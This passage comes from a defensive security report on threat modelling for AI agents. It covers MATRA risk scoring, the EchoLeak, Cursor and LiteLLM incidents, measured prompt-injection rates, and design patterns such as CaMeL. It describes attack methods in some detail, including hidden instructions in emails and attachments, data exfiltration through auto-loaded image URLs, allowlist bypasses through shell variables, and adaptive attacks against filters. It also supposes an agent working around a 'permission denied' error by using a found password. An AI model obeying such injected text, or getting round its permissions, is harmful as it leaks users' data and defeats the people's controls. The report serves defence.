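| Workspace | Source code or passwords leak | High |
| Memory | False entries get into long-term memory | Moderate |
| Database | Heavy queries stop bookings and payments | High |
| Database | Customers' personal data and bookings leak | High |
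| Database | Booking or invoice records become corrupt | High |
| The assistant | A changed setting weakens its security | High |
| Customers | The assistant sends them phishing messages | High |

Eight of the nine harms have the same rating, so the order of priorities depends almost entirely on likelihood.

### Attack trees

The third stage, tree construction, uses a method that Schneier (1999) explained in *Attack Trees* with the example of a safe. The thief's goal is at the root of the tree, and the ways to reach it branch out below. The thief needs only one branch at an OR node, such as picking the lock or learning the combination, but needs every branch at an AND node. If the branches have costs, the cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest branch, and the cost of an AND node is the sum of its branches.

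Defending one branch of an attack tree can raise the attacker's cost only as far as the cost of the next cheapest branch. In Schneier's example of robbing a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of robbing the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the thief could use threats instead.

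Each MATRA tree has a harm at its root and, below it, the objectives an attacker must all achieve to cause that harm. To leak customer data, for example, an attacker must manipulate the model and get the data out. Each objective branches into techniques, which the analyst takes from catalogues such as OWASP's. Each technique branches into vectors, the specific forms it takes in this system. Indirect prompt injection is a technique, and a hidden instruction in a support email is one of its vectors. In a tree for an accident, unexpected model behaviour replaces manipulation.

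### The arithmetic

In the last stage, risk quantification, the analyst rates each vector by combining two judgements. The first, capability fit, compares what the attacker can do with the skill the vector requires.

| Attacker's capability | Low skill needed | Moderate skill needed | High skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

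The second judgement is how likely the vector is to succeed against the controls already in place. A second table combines the two into the likelihood of the vector:

| Capability fit | Success unlikely | Success moderately likely | Success likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

An attacker will choose the easiest vector, so each objective takes the highest likelihood among its vectors. The attacker also needs every objective, so the harm as a whole takes the lowest likelihood among the objectives. With low, moderate and high scored as 1, 2 and 3,

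$$L = \min_{o}\,\max_{v \in o} L_v \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Risk} = L \times I,$$

where $o$ stands for an objective, $v$ for one of its vectors and $I$ for the impact. A product of 1 is a very low risk, 2 is low, 3 or 4 is moderate, 6 is high and 9 is very high.

### Theft of customer data

In the main worked example, a malicious customer sends a support email whose attachment contains hidden instructions, for instance in invisible characters. The assistant reads the attachment, looks up other customers' records and sends them out within a single turn. It could send them by email or with a shell command that contacts the attacker's server. It could also put the data into the web address of an image in its Telegram reply to the developer. Telegram loads images automatically, so whoever runs the server at that address receives the data without anyone clicking.

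| Set-up | Manipulating the model | Getting data out | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High (3) | High (3) | High (3) | 9 |
| Sandbox without network access | High (3) | High (3) | High (3) | 9 |
| Sandbox, email allow-list and output sanitisation | High (3) | Low (1) | High (3) | 3 |

The sandbox blocks the shell command, but the assistant sends messages through the gateway, which runs outside the sandbox according to OpenClaw's documentation. Email and the Telegram image therefore still work, and the score stays at 9. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a similar limit in the coding agent Claude Code, whose sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's file tools or external tool servers. A register entry marked "sandboxed" is of little use unless it also lists the tools that run inside the sandbox.

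Van hamme and colleagues bring the risk down to 3 by adding an allow-list, which limits the addresses the assistant may email, and output sanitisation, which removes or rewrites suspicious web addresses in its replies. The likelihood of manipulating the model stays high throughout because the assistant has to read customers' emails to do its job, so the risk falls only because the controls limit what a deceived model can do.

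The score of 3 is too generous, though. The attacker in this scenario is a customer, and the assistant's job includes replying to customers. An allow-list that permits those replies also permits the assistant to send the attacker everybody else's bookings. The developer would have to approve replies before they go out, or let the assistant look up only the records of the customer it is answering.

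Van hamme and colleagues note that the browser also runs outside the container and can carry data out, but neither of their two added controls limits which addresses it opens. OpenClaw's security roadmap describes a tool that sends the assistant's network traffic through a proxy, where the owner can block destinations. According to the roadmap, some kinds of connection can bypass the proxy. A proxy would not replace output sanitisation, because Telegram, not the assistant, requests the image.

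### A database change that nobody intended

MATRA scores accidents as well as attacks. In its main example of an accident, the developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The assistant writes a valid database command but leaves out the payment condition, so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment software attempts refunds, and the sales reports show the wrong revenue.

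This harm also has two objectives: the model must write a wrong command, and the command must take effect. Van hamme and colleagues rate the first as moderately likely. The second is highly likely because the assistant can change anything in the database. The lower likelihood is moderate, so the risk is $2 \times 3 = 6$. If the assistant can only read the database, the second likelihood falls to low and the risk falls to $1 \times 3 = 3$.

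Similar accidents have happened. TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* mentions a February 2026 report that Meta's director of AI safety raced to stop OpenClaw from deleting her email inbox.

The read-only role prevents the assistant from cancelling bookings, which is what the developer asked it to do, and the score doesn't include this drawback. The role also protects the database only if the assistant has no other way to write to it, but the workspace contains a file with the live database password. Unless the developer moves that file, the assistant might respond to a "permission denied" error by finding the password and using it.

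Van hamme and colleagues suggest the milder control of running the change provisionally and asking the developer to confirm it. This keeps the function, but according to the roadmap, OpenClaw's users tend to switch approvals off after a few minutes of constant prompts. Confirmation requests should therefore be rare and state how many bookings the command will cancel.

A competitor could also attack the same database by planting an instruction on a web page that makes the assistant run a query pairing every booking with every other. With 100,000 bookings, the result would have 10 billion rows, enough to take down the service. This threat scores 9, or 3 with limits on the running time, estimated computation and number of queries. These limits would not stop the mistaken cancellation, because it takes little computation. The read-only role would not stop the competitor's query, which only reads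 data. The sandbox helps with neither threat, because the assistant needs access to the database.

### The judgements behind the scores

The scores are less precise than they look, because each one starts from an expert's opinion. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental damage to the database as moderate and deliberate damage as high, but each harm takes the highest impact rating given for any source, so the mistaken cancellation scores 6. With the accidental rating, it would score 4, or 2 with the read-only role. Given the refunds and the angry customers, the higher rating seems more accurate here, but the owner should make that choice knowingly.

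The risk score for data theft depends on how much skill the attack is judged to need. The customer's capability is low, so with effective controls in place, the tables give a low likelihood and a risk of 3 only if getting the data out needs at least moderate skill. If low skill is enough, the likelihood is moderate and the risk is 6. Van hamme and colleagues themselves write that the attack needs no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message containing instructions.

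OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft that the project's community maintains, rates the remaining risk of data theft by message as medium, because OpenClaw has some checks on outgoing messages. But Van hamme and colleagues rate data theft by email as highly likely to succeed. The draft covers only hostile threats, so it doesn't rate the mistaken cancellation.

The draft also shows why fixed tables are useful. It gives credential theft by a malicious add-on and the running of unauthorised commands the same medium likelihood and critical impact, yet it rates the first a critical risk and the second a high one without explaining the difference. MATRA's tables prevent this inconsistency because the same inputs always give the same score, and anyone who disagrees with a score can find the rating they dispute.

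MATRA's results also depend on which threat sources the analyst includes. None of the four sources is a publisher of malicious add-ons, although the developer's email plugin comes from the community. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious add-on that bypassed OpenClaw's command checks and installed malware. They studied 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January and April 2026, of which 121 concerned the gateway, 28 the distribution of add-ons, and only 11 the text that the model reads.

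MATRA mostly covers ways to misuse a system that works as designed, but most of these advisories describe software that did not work as designed. For example, the filter that restricts which commands the assistant may run identifies a command from its text, and attackers could get past it by abbreviating an option or splitting a line. Analysts should check that a control works before they rate an attack as unlikely to succeed because of it.

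The ratings also go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) reports that the August release lets several people share a session, though its developers say the access settings are not a security boundary. The release also stores part of the conversation unencrypted in the browser's files. Van hamme and colleagues had treated the confidentiality of conversation history as not applicable, which was reasonable for one person on a private machine. A developer who now shares a session or a computer would have to add a threat source and a harm.

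### The weakest link and the whole attack surface

Scoring a defence by the easiest path is sound when an attacker can try several, but the score doesn't reflect partial progress. Suppose the data can leave by shell command, email, Telegram or browser. The sandbox closes the first route, a strict email control the second and output sanitisation the third, but the score stays at 9 until the developer also restricts the browser, when it falls to 3.

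Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at the whole attack surface, meaning all the vectors that remain feasible, although they describe this view only in words, without scoring it. A simple count would fall from four to three with the sandbox, which helps in planning the work and showing that spending so far has had an effect. But a count can also make a system look safer than it is, because a system with one easily exploited vector looks better than one with three that hardly ever work. The weakest-link score is the better basis for deciding whether to accept a risk, and the list of remaining vectors can accompany it as a plan for the next repairs.

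MITRE (2026) looked at OpenClaw more broadly, graphing the attack paths it had investigated to find recurring techniques. Prompt injection, tool misuse and changes to the agent's settings came up often. The graph helps a team find one repair that would interrupt many attacks, but the most frequent technique may not be the easiest to fix. Prompt injection would be among the most frequent techniques for almost any agent, and in MATRA's trees it is the objective still rated high whatever the developer does.

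The min-max rule can also understate a risk, as Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge, when several moderate paths lead to the same harm. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66,$$

but the rule keeps the rating of a single route. Across objectives the error can go the other way. If an attack needs two independent steps that each succeed 30% of the time, it succeeds only 9% of the time, whereas the rule again keeps the rating for 30%. Within a single assistant the steps are probably not independent, since a model that obeys the instruction to look up the records is likely to obey the instruction to send them.

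Weaknesses may also combine in ways that nobody put into the tree. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the weaknesses in three advisories, each rated only moderate or high, together let an attacker go from one of the model's tool calls to running any code on the host machine without logging in. They attribute such chains to OpenClaw checking trust separately in each layer, so fixing one layer may not break the chain. A tree can represent the chain as an AND node, but only if the analyst has noticed the connection.

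Van hamme and colleagues tested MATRA on one system with one agent, and they leave the spread of attacks between agents to future work. To apply MATRA to the claims pipeline, the insurer would need an objective for each point where one agent passes a hostile request to the next. Under the min-max rule, an additional agent lowers the risk only if it is harder to deceive than all the others. This assumption is sensible when all the agents run on the same model and tend to fall for the same text. If the agents fail independently, the rule will overstate the risk, by more with each agent added to the chain.

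## Three incidents as tests of a threat model

The claims pipeline is invented, and Van hamme and colleagues imagined the developer who runs OpenClaw, so neither example shows whether a threat model made in advance would have caught a real failure. Three documented cases allow a partial check. The first is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files. The flaw became public in 2025 and let a single email make Copilot disclose data without the user clicking anything. The second, listed as CVE-2026-22708 in the public CVE record of software flaws, is in the coding tool Cursor, where a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker. The third is the backdoored LiteLLM package of March 2026.

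Researchers demonstrated the Copilot and Cursor flaws, but there is no public evidence that an attacker used either. The LiteLLM attack stole credentials from companies. Each attack path crossed two boundaries, so defenders had two places to stop it.

| Case | Boundaries crossed | STRIDE | OWASP | Nearest claims threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Stranger's email → Copilot's prompt; Copilot's answer → outside server | Information disclosure | ASI01 | C2 and C3 |
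| Cursor | Outside text → coding agent; coding agent → command shell | Elevation of privilege | ASI05 | None, as no claims agent runs commands |
| LiteLLM | Compromised scanner → LiteLLM's build system; LiteLLM → its users | Tampering | ASI04 | C7 |

### EchoLeak

Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the user's mail and files and puts the relevant passages into the model's prompt. A stranger's email can therefore end up in the prompt next to confidential documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that instructions in such an email could make Copilot send out any data in its prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that the researchers told Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the patch in May.

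Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In that attack, the model puts private data into a web address, and the data reaches the attacker's server when someone opens the link. Neither EchoLeak nor the Telegram image in the OpenClaw scenario needed anyone to open a link.

A threat model made beforehand should have listed this attack. Greshake and colleagues had described injection by email in 2023, and Willison's warning covers any system that combines private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. A team tracing outside text through the system would get from the email to the prompt to the answer in a few steps. It could still miss that the answer can send data out, because an assistant that only displays answers doesn't appear to have a sending tool.

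Microsoft evidently anticipated at least part of the attack, because it had defences against it. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes a chain of bypasses that evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and got around its removal of links. The mistake was to trust those defences. An attacker can write one email that gets past both filters, even though they look like independent layers in a threat register.

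A stronger control would stop the program that displays the answer from contacting outside servers. It would work even if the model followed the instructions in the email, provided that none of the permitted addresses passes requests on to other servers. Microsoft could also keep strangers' emails out of the search, but then Copilot couldn't answer questions about a new customer's message.

Copilot's customers had fewer choices because Microsoft fixed the leak in its own service and they had nothing to install. A customer could have listed the leak in its register months earlier, but the most useful response available would have been to limit which files Copilot could search.

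The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft makes the stronger claim that attackers did not access sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft runs the service and can search its records, so its statement is some evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

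### Cursor's approved commands

Cursor's agent can run commands on a developer's computer. In the affected mode, the developer lists commands the agent may run without asking, and expects it to request approval before running any others. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) records that before version 2.3, the agent ran certain commands built into the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) without approval, even when they were not on the list.

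Those commands could change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they run. Hostile text in a project's files could therefore make the agent change a setting so that a command the developer considered safe would do something else. The developer's list made this easier because the agent would run every command on it unattended.

An empty allowlist didn't stop the attacks either. danusminimus's *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)* describes some attacks that need no click and others in which the developer approves a harmless-looking command that then runs the attacker's code. In the claims pipeline, the handler in C8 reads a misleading summary, whereas the Cursor developer would have seen the exact command and still not known what it would do.

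Any competent threat model of a coding agent would include hidden text that makes it run a harmful command. The team would then probably have named the list of approved commands as the control and lowered the rating. Docker (2026) points out that such lists rest on the assumption that anything dangerous will appear as a prompt the user can refuse. To find the flaw, the team would have had to draw the shell's settings as a data store and ask who could write to it. STRIDE per element raises that question, but few agent diagrams are that detailed.

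Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3. A more general remedy is to start each command with a fresh set of variables, so that one command's changes can't affect the next. A container without passwords or network access would limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. The container should be separate from the editor, because this flaw also bypassed the sandbox, according to danusminimus.

Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-22708* lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10 for the flaw and an exploit-prediction score of 0.001. That score is the estimated probability, about one in a thousand, that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days. A team that copied the 9.8 into its likelihood column would rank the threat far too high.

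The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation of the flaw as "none" on 14 January 2026, the day the security firm Pillar Security disclosed it, so the entry can't rule out later attacks. Such attacks would be hard to detect because the last command to run would be one the developer uses every day.

### LiteLLM's poisoned releases

The LiteLLM attack involved no prompt injection. On 19 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a compromised version of Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically, and the attackers took the passwords for publishing LiteLLM releases. On 24 March, they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which developers install Python software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, name three causes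 in *Security Townhall Updates*: the build system didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing passwords.

The malware collected passwords and keys from any machine that installed it. It ran whenever Python started, even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

Accounts of the scale differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in 2 hours and 32 minutes. These figures are the best to use because PyPI runs the index and imposed the quarantine itself. OWASP's June report gives nearly 47,000 downloads in three hours, but this seems to combine two separate measurements. Willison (2026) cites an analysis that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff also say that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while an NHS Digital alert puts the quarantine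 almost three hours after the upload.

These figures don't measure the number of victims, since one company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day. The stolen files give better evidence. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock obtained 433,909 of them and linked 118,829 to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security firm, reached a similar total and stressed that the total measured exposure, not confirmed breaches.

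The theft of credentials is therefore confirmed, but their later use mostly isn't. Hudson Rock links the data to recent ransomware attacks by inferring what the attackers ["likely obtained"](Hudson Rock) beforehand. Exposed credentials did remain usable at one large technology company. It told the researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had replaced them all, but when he tried them, as its disclosure policy allowed, almost all still worked.

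A firm using LiteLLM could easily have included a compromised package in its threat model, as the claims team did in C7, without foreseeing how the attack would begin. A lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of each package, would have kept the new release out however the attackers had made it. A cooldown, a rule against installing any package less than, say, three days old, would also have kept it out. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers who ran its official Docker image, a ready-made bundle with fixed package versions, were not affected. But PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version, and of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% allowed the malicious versions.

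Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining them with a vulnerability scanner. But a scanner that inspects everything often has access to all of it, so LiteLLM's threat model needed a row for the scanner Trivy. LiteLLM's developers have since begun to separate scanning from publishing and to replace the stored passwords with short-lived ones.

Those repairs did not prevent a second attack. According to LiteLLM's account (2026), its release pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version on 21 October. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) traces this to May, when somebody put a key for an experimental agent platform in a public repository. The team noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. The platform used the code organisation owner's login, so an attacker who reached the platform could change any repository.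 In the claims list this is C6, an over-broad credential, leading to C7.

After March, LiteLLM had also restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the team had relaxed the restriction that same week so that two engineers could ship daily fixes. A register that still listed the laptop as the control would have been a few days out of date.

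LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe in the March attack but not in the October one. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that images with labels such as "latest" contained the malware for about two and a half hours. A firm that switched to the official image after March and always took the latest version would have installed the malware. Checking the signature would not have helped, because LiteLLM's own system had signed the release. Pinning a fixed version or waiting three days before installing a new release would have stopped both attacks. This time there was also early evidence of misuse. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

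### How often web pages are hostile

The three cases show what can happen but not how often an agent will meet hostile text. In April 2026, Google published a study of how common such text is on the public web. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that releases monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. They first looked for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore instructions, then used the Gemini model to judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

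Most of the passages found by phrase alone were harmless, often because they came from articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections included:

- pranks, such as hidden text telling an assistant to change its tone
- guidance from site owners on what a summary of their page should include
- promotion, in which a business tells assistants to favour it over others
- attempts to keep agents away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading
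- attempts to steal data or delete the files on a user's machine

Google classed only the attempts at theft and deletion as malicious. It found few attempts at theft, and judged both kinds to be crude and mostly the work of individuals running experiments or pranks. This classification suits a general survey, but an insurer would also count some of the others as attacks. A repair shop that tells AI readers to recommend it is attacking the research agent's judgement, and the endless page is a version of C9.

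The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size, which could explain some of the growth. Two dates are a weak basis for a forecast, but at the same pace the total would roughly triple in a year ($1.32^4 \approx 3.0$).

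The security company Forcepoint also searched for injections on the web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did, however, see the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

Even an exact count would be of little use in estimating the risk to the claims pipeline. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, pages behind a login, and all private email and attachments. More importantly, the research agent opens the address printed on an invoice, which a dishonest claimant can choose. If one page in a million were hostile, an agent reading 1,000 random pages a day would meet one about every three years, but a fraudster could send the research agent to one at any time.

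The insurer can estimate its own rate by having people check a sample of incoming claims. Finding nothing would still leave some doubt. When $n$ randomly chosen items contain no hostile one, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 clean emails, the rate of hostile emails could still be as high as one in 1,000. An insurer that receives 50,000 emails a year would then have to allow for up to 50 of them.

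Low rates also explain why Google needed three stages of checking. Suppose that one email in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of honest emails. The share of flagged emails that are really hostile is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.009,$$

or fewer than one in a hundred. A person who reviews the flagged emails will therefore see mostly honest ones, and may stop looking carefully.

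### What public counts say about likelihood

Public incident databases don't count attempts, so they can't supply the missing rate or confirm OWASP's argument that good defences keep prompt injection out of the databases. Their entries also record different things. EchoLeak and the Cursor flaw each have a CVE number and a severity score above 9, but no known victim. The March attack on LiteLLM exposed some 2,500 organisations and may still count as a single incident.

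Databases can introduce errors when they summarise news reports. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, gives the number of affected software pipelines as 434,000. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) gives that as the approximate number of stolen files. The monitor also dates the entry to August, when the stolen data came to light, so a chart of incidents by month could show the attack five months late.

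Incident records are more useful for grading evidence on NIST's scale. EchoLeak justifies grading C2 as "anticipated", because a trusted source has reported a working attack of that kind. C7 could be "expected" if any of the insurer's peers or partners were among the companies exposed in March. Each grade gives the team a reason to keep the threat on its list, though neither is a probability.

A firm can sometimes go further by combining a public incident with facts about its own system. Suppose that its build system installs the newest LiteLLM from PyPI once a day, at a random time. The malicious versions were available for 152 minutes in March and 104 minutes in October, and a day has 1,440 minutes. The chance that the firm would have installed at least one of them is

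$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{152}{1440}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{104}{1440}\right) \approx 0.17.$$

A firm that installs the newest version every ten minutes would have been hit both times. With a three-day cooldown, it would have avoided both attacks, but it could still be hit by one that stays hidden for longer.

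## Input filters and designs that separate reading from acting

Most defences against prompt injection, including the two filters that failed to stop EchoLeak, try to keep the model from being deceived. The alternative is to design the agent so that the model that reads outside text can't act. The evidence favours this design for preventing serious harms, but agents built this way complete fewer tasks and aren't protected against false statements in the text.

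### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested with fixed lists of known attacks or generic attack software. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence by trying hostile text, scoring the defended system's responses and revising the best attempts.

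They ran this loop in four ways. They used the model's internal calculations to find changes to the text that would help the attack, trained an attacker model by rewarding its successes, and had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. For the fourth, they held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
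| Prompting | Spotlighting marks off outside text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO adds an optimised safety instruction | Over 95% against spotlighting and sandwiching, 96–98% against RPO |
| Training | StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers train the model on examples of attacks | 100%, 96% and 100% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor classify text as safe or hostile | 71% against PIGuard, over 90% against the others |
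| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel tests whether a text distracts a model from a secret task, and MELON reruns the agent without the user's request to see if it makes the same tool calls | Every case against Data Sentinel, 76% against MELON (95% if the attacker knows how it works) |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The other ten defend against prompt injection. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive attacks. If a team used those percentages as its scores on NIST's scale, it would rate the chance of harm very low in the first case and very high in the second, even though the defence is the same.

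Many of the successful attack texts looked harmless. A common trick was to present the hostile action as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help, because the agent takes the hostile step in order to fulfil that request. A detector that reads the sentence out of context can't flag it without also flagging many legitimate ones.

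The tests favoured the attackers, who had large computing budgets and, when attacking detectors, saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A job applicant who submits a CV gets no such feedback, but can practise on any publicly available detector. The attack on MELON also succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defence. These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks.

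Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the attacks Google found on the public web were unsophisticated. A filter is therefore a reason to lower the estimate of how many crude attacks reach the agent, but not to rate a determined attacker as unlikely to succeed.

### Repeated attempts and connected services

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had seen a similar jump in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace, travel, chat and banking tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workplace tasks to develop new attacks for this model, which succeeded 81% of the time on the tasks they had held back. The new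 attacks also worked in the other three settings. The model is now two years old, so these rates are out of date.

CAISI also repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n,$$

which is practically 100% for these numbers. Some attacks must therefore have failed nearly every time, while others worked easily. An average from a benchmark is thus a poor estimate for any particular pipeline, and a team should test the harmful actions that its own agents could take.

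Agents that connect several services give attackers more openings. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight models on 215 scenarios across 24 business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to email an account summary to the account's owner, but a note in the customer record states that such summaries now go to a compliance address, which belongs to the attacker. An attacker model wrote new text for each run and had up to five attempts. Attack success rates ranged from 32% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. In 50 further scenarios, text in one service had to cause a harmful action in another, and the attacks succeeded 68% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5.

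These rates are upper bounds, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios that had already fooled Haiku at least partly. Attacks almost never succeeded (0 to 2%) when the user had set an explicit limit such as "update ONLY the description", which may be the more useful finding. Precise requests add no overhead, though they can't cover every case.

Dingeto and Leeney, who work for StackOne Technologies, also built a detector, AgentRedGuard. It cut successful attacks from about 87% to 11% and flagged none of 110 realistic harmless texts. But they tested it by replaying attacks that had worked without it, and didn't let the attacker revise them. The detector recognises surface signs such as imitation audit-log entries, which an attacker could learn to leave out. Its 11% is therefore comparable to the figures originally reported for the twelve defences, not to those of Nasr and colleagues.

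### How current models do

Newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 test cases on each of five models in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Without any added defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model can resist attacks. Only 2.1% of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded, but the model completed just 28% of the legitimate tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks.

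*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, participants also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing what the agent had done. But they saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, which a real outsider rarely would.

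According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. A three-week bounty programme extends the search to agents in production.

Automated attacks have improved too. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, September 2026) reports that two earlier automated methods never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra, while its own trained attacker succeeded in 45.0% of test cases within ten attempts. The same attacker reached 47.3% against GPT-6-Luna, a model it had never trained on. A single attempt against GPT-5.6-Terra worked 18.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would have succeeded in about 87% of cases rather than 45.0%, so the weakness is concentrated in certain tasks, as in CAISI's test.

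Anthropic reports the best result for a product. In a test it commissioned of Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models as of July 2026. If those attempts were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as $3/720$, or about 0.4%, but real attackers don't choose attacks at random. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a package's test instructions include running a second, malicious package.

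Current models are good enough to change a threat's rating, then, but only for the model and the kind of attack tested.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the rule that once an agent has read outside text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current kinds of models, so each of their six patterns limits what the agent can do. The examples here adapt the patterns to the recruitment firm.

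| Pattern | How it works | In the recruitment pipeline | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A candidate's question gets one of ten standard replies | Get the wrong reply chosen |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before it reads anything | The agent reads today's interviews, then emails them to the head of recruitment | Change what the email says |
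| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the system combines the answers | One model per CV reports whether the candidate has a driving licence | Get a false "yes" for its own CV |
| Dual LLM | A planning model uses tools but handles outside text only as named variables, which a model without tools fills in | The planner sends an invitation to "address 1" without seeing the address | Change the address |
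| Code then execute | The planning model writes a whole program that calls tools and reading models | The program opens a CV, extracts the address and sends the invitation | Change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes text from the prompt once it has served its purpose | A candidate's question becomes a database search, and the model answers from the results alone | Influence the search |

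The patterns limit what an attacker can achieve by deceiving the model, usually to one wrong value in an action the user had already requested, but none of them makes the model harder to deceive. With map-reduce, for instance, a candidate who puts malicious instructions in a CV can improve their own result, as they could by lying about a licence, but can't affect anyone else's.

### CaMeL step by step

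CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) builds on the dual LLM and code patterns and also records where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. As an example task, a recruiter might ask the agent to send confidential interview questions to the outside assessor named in an agency's latest email.

1. The planning model sees the recruiter's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the email, gets the assessor's address from it and sends the questions there.
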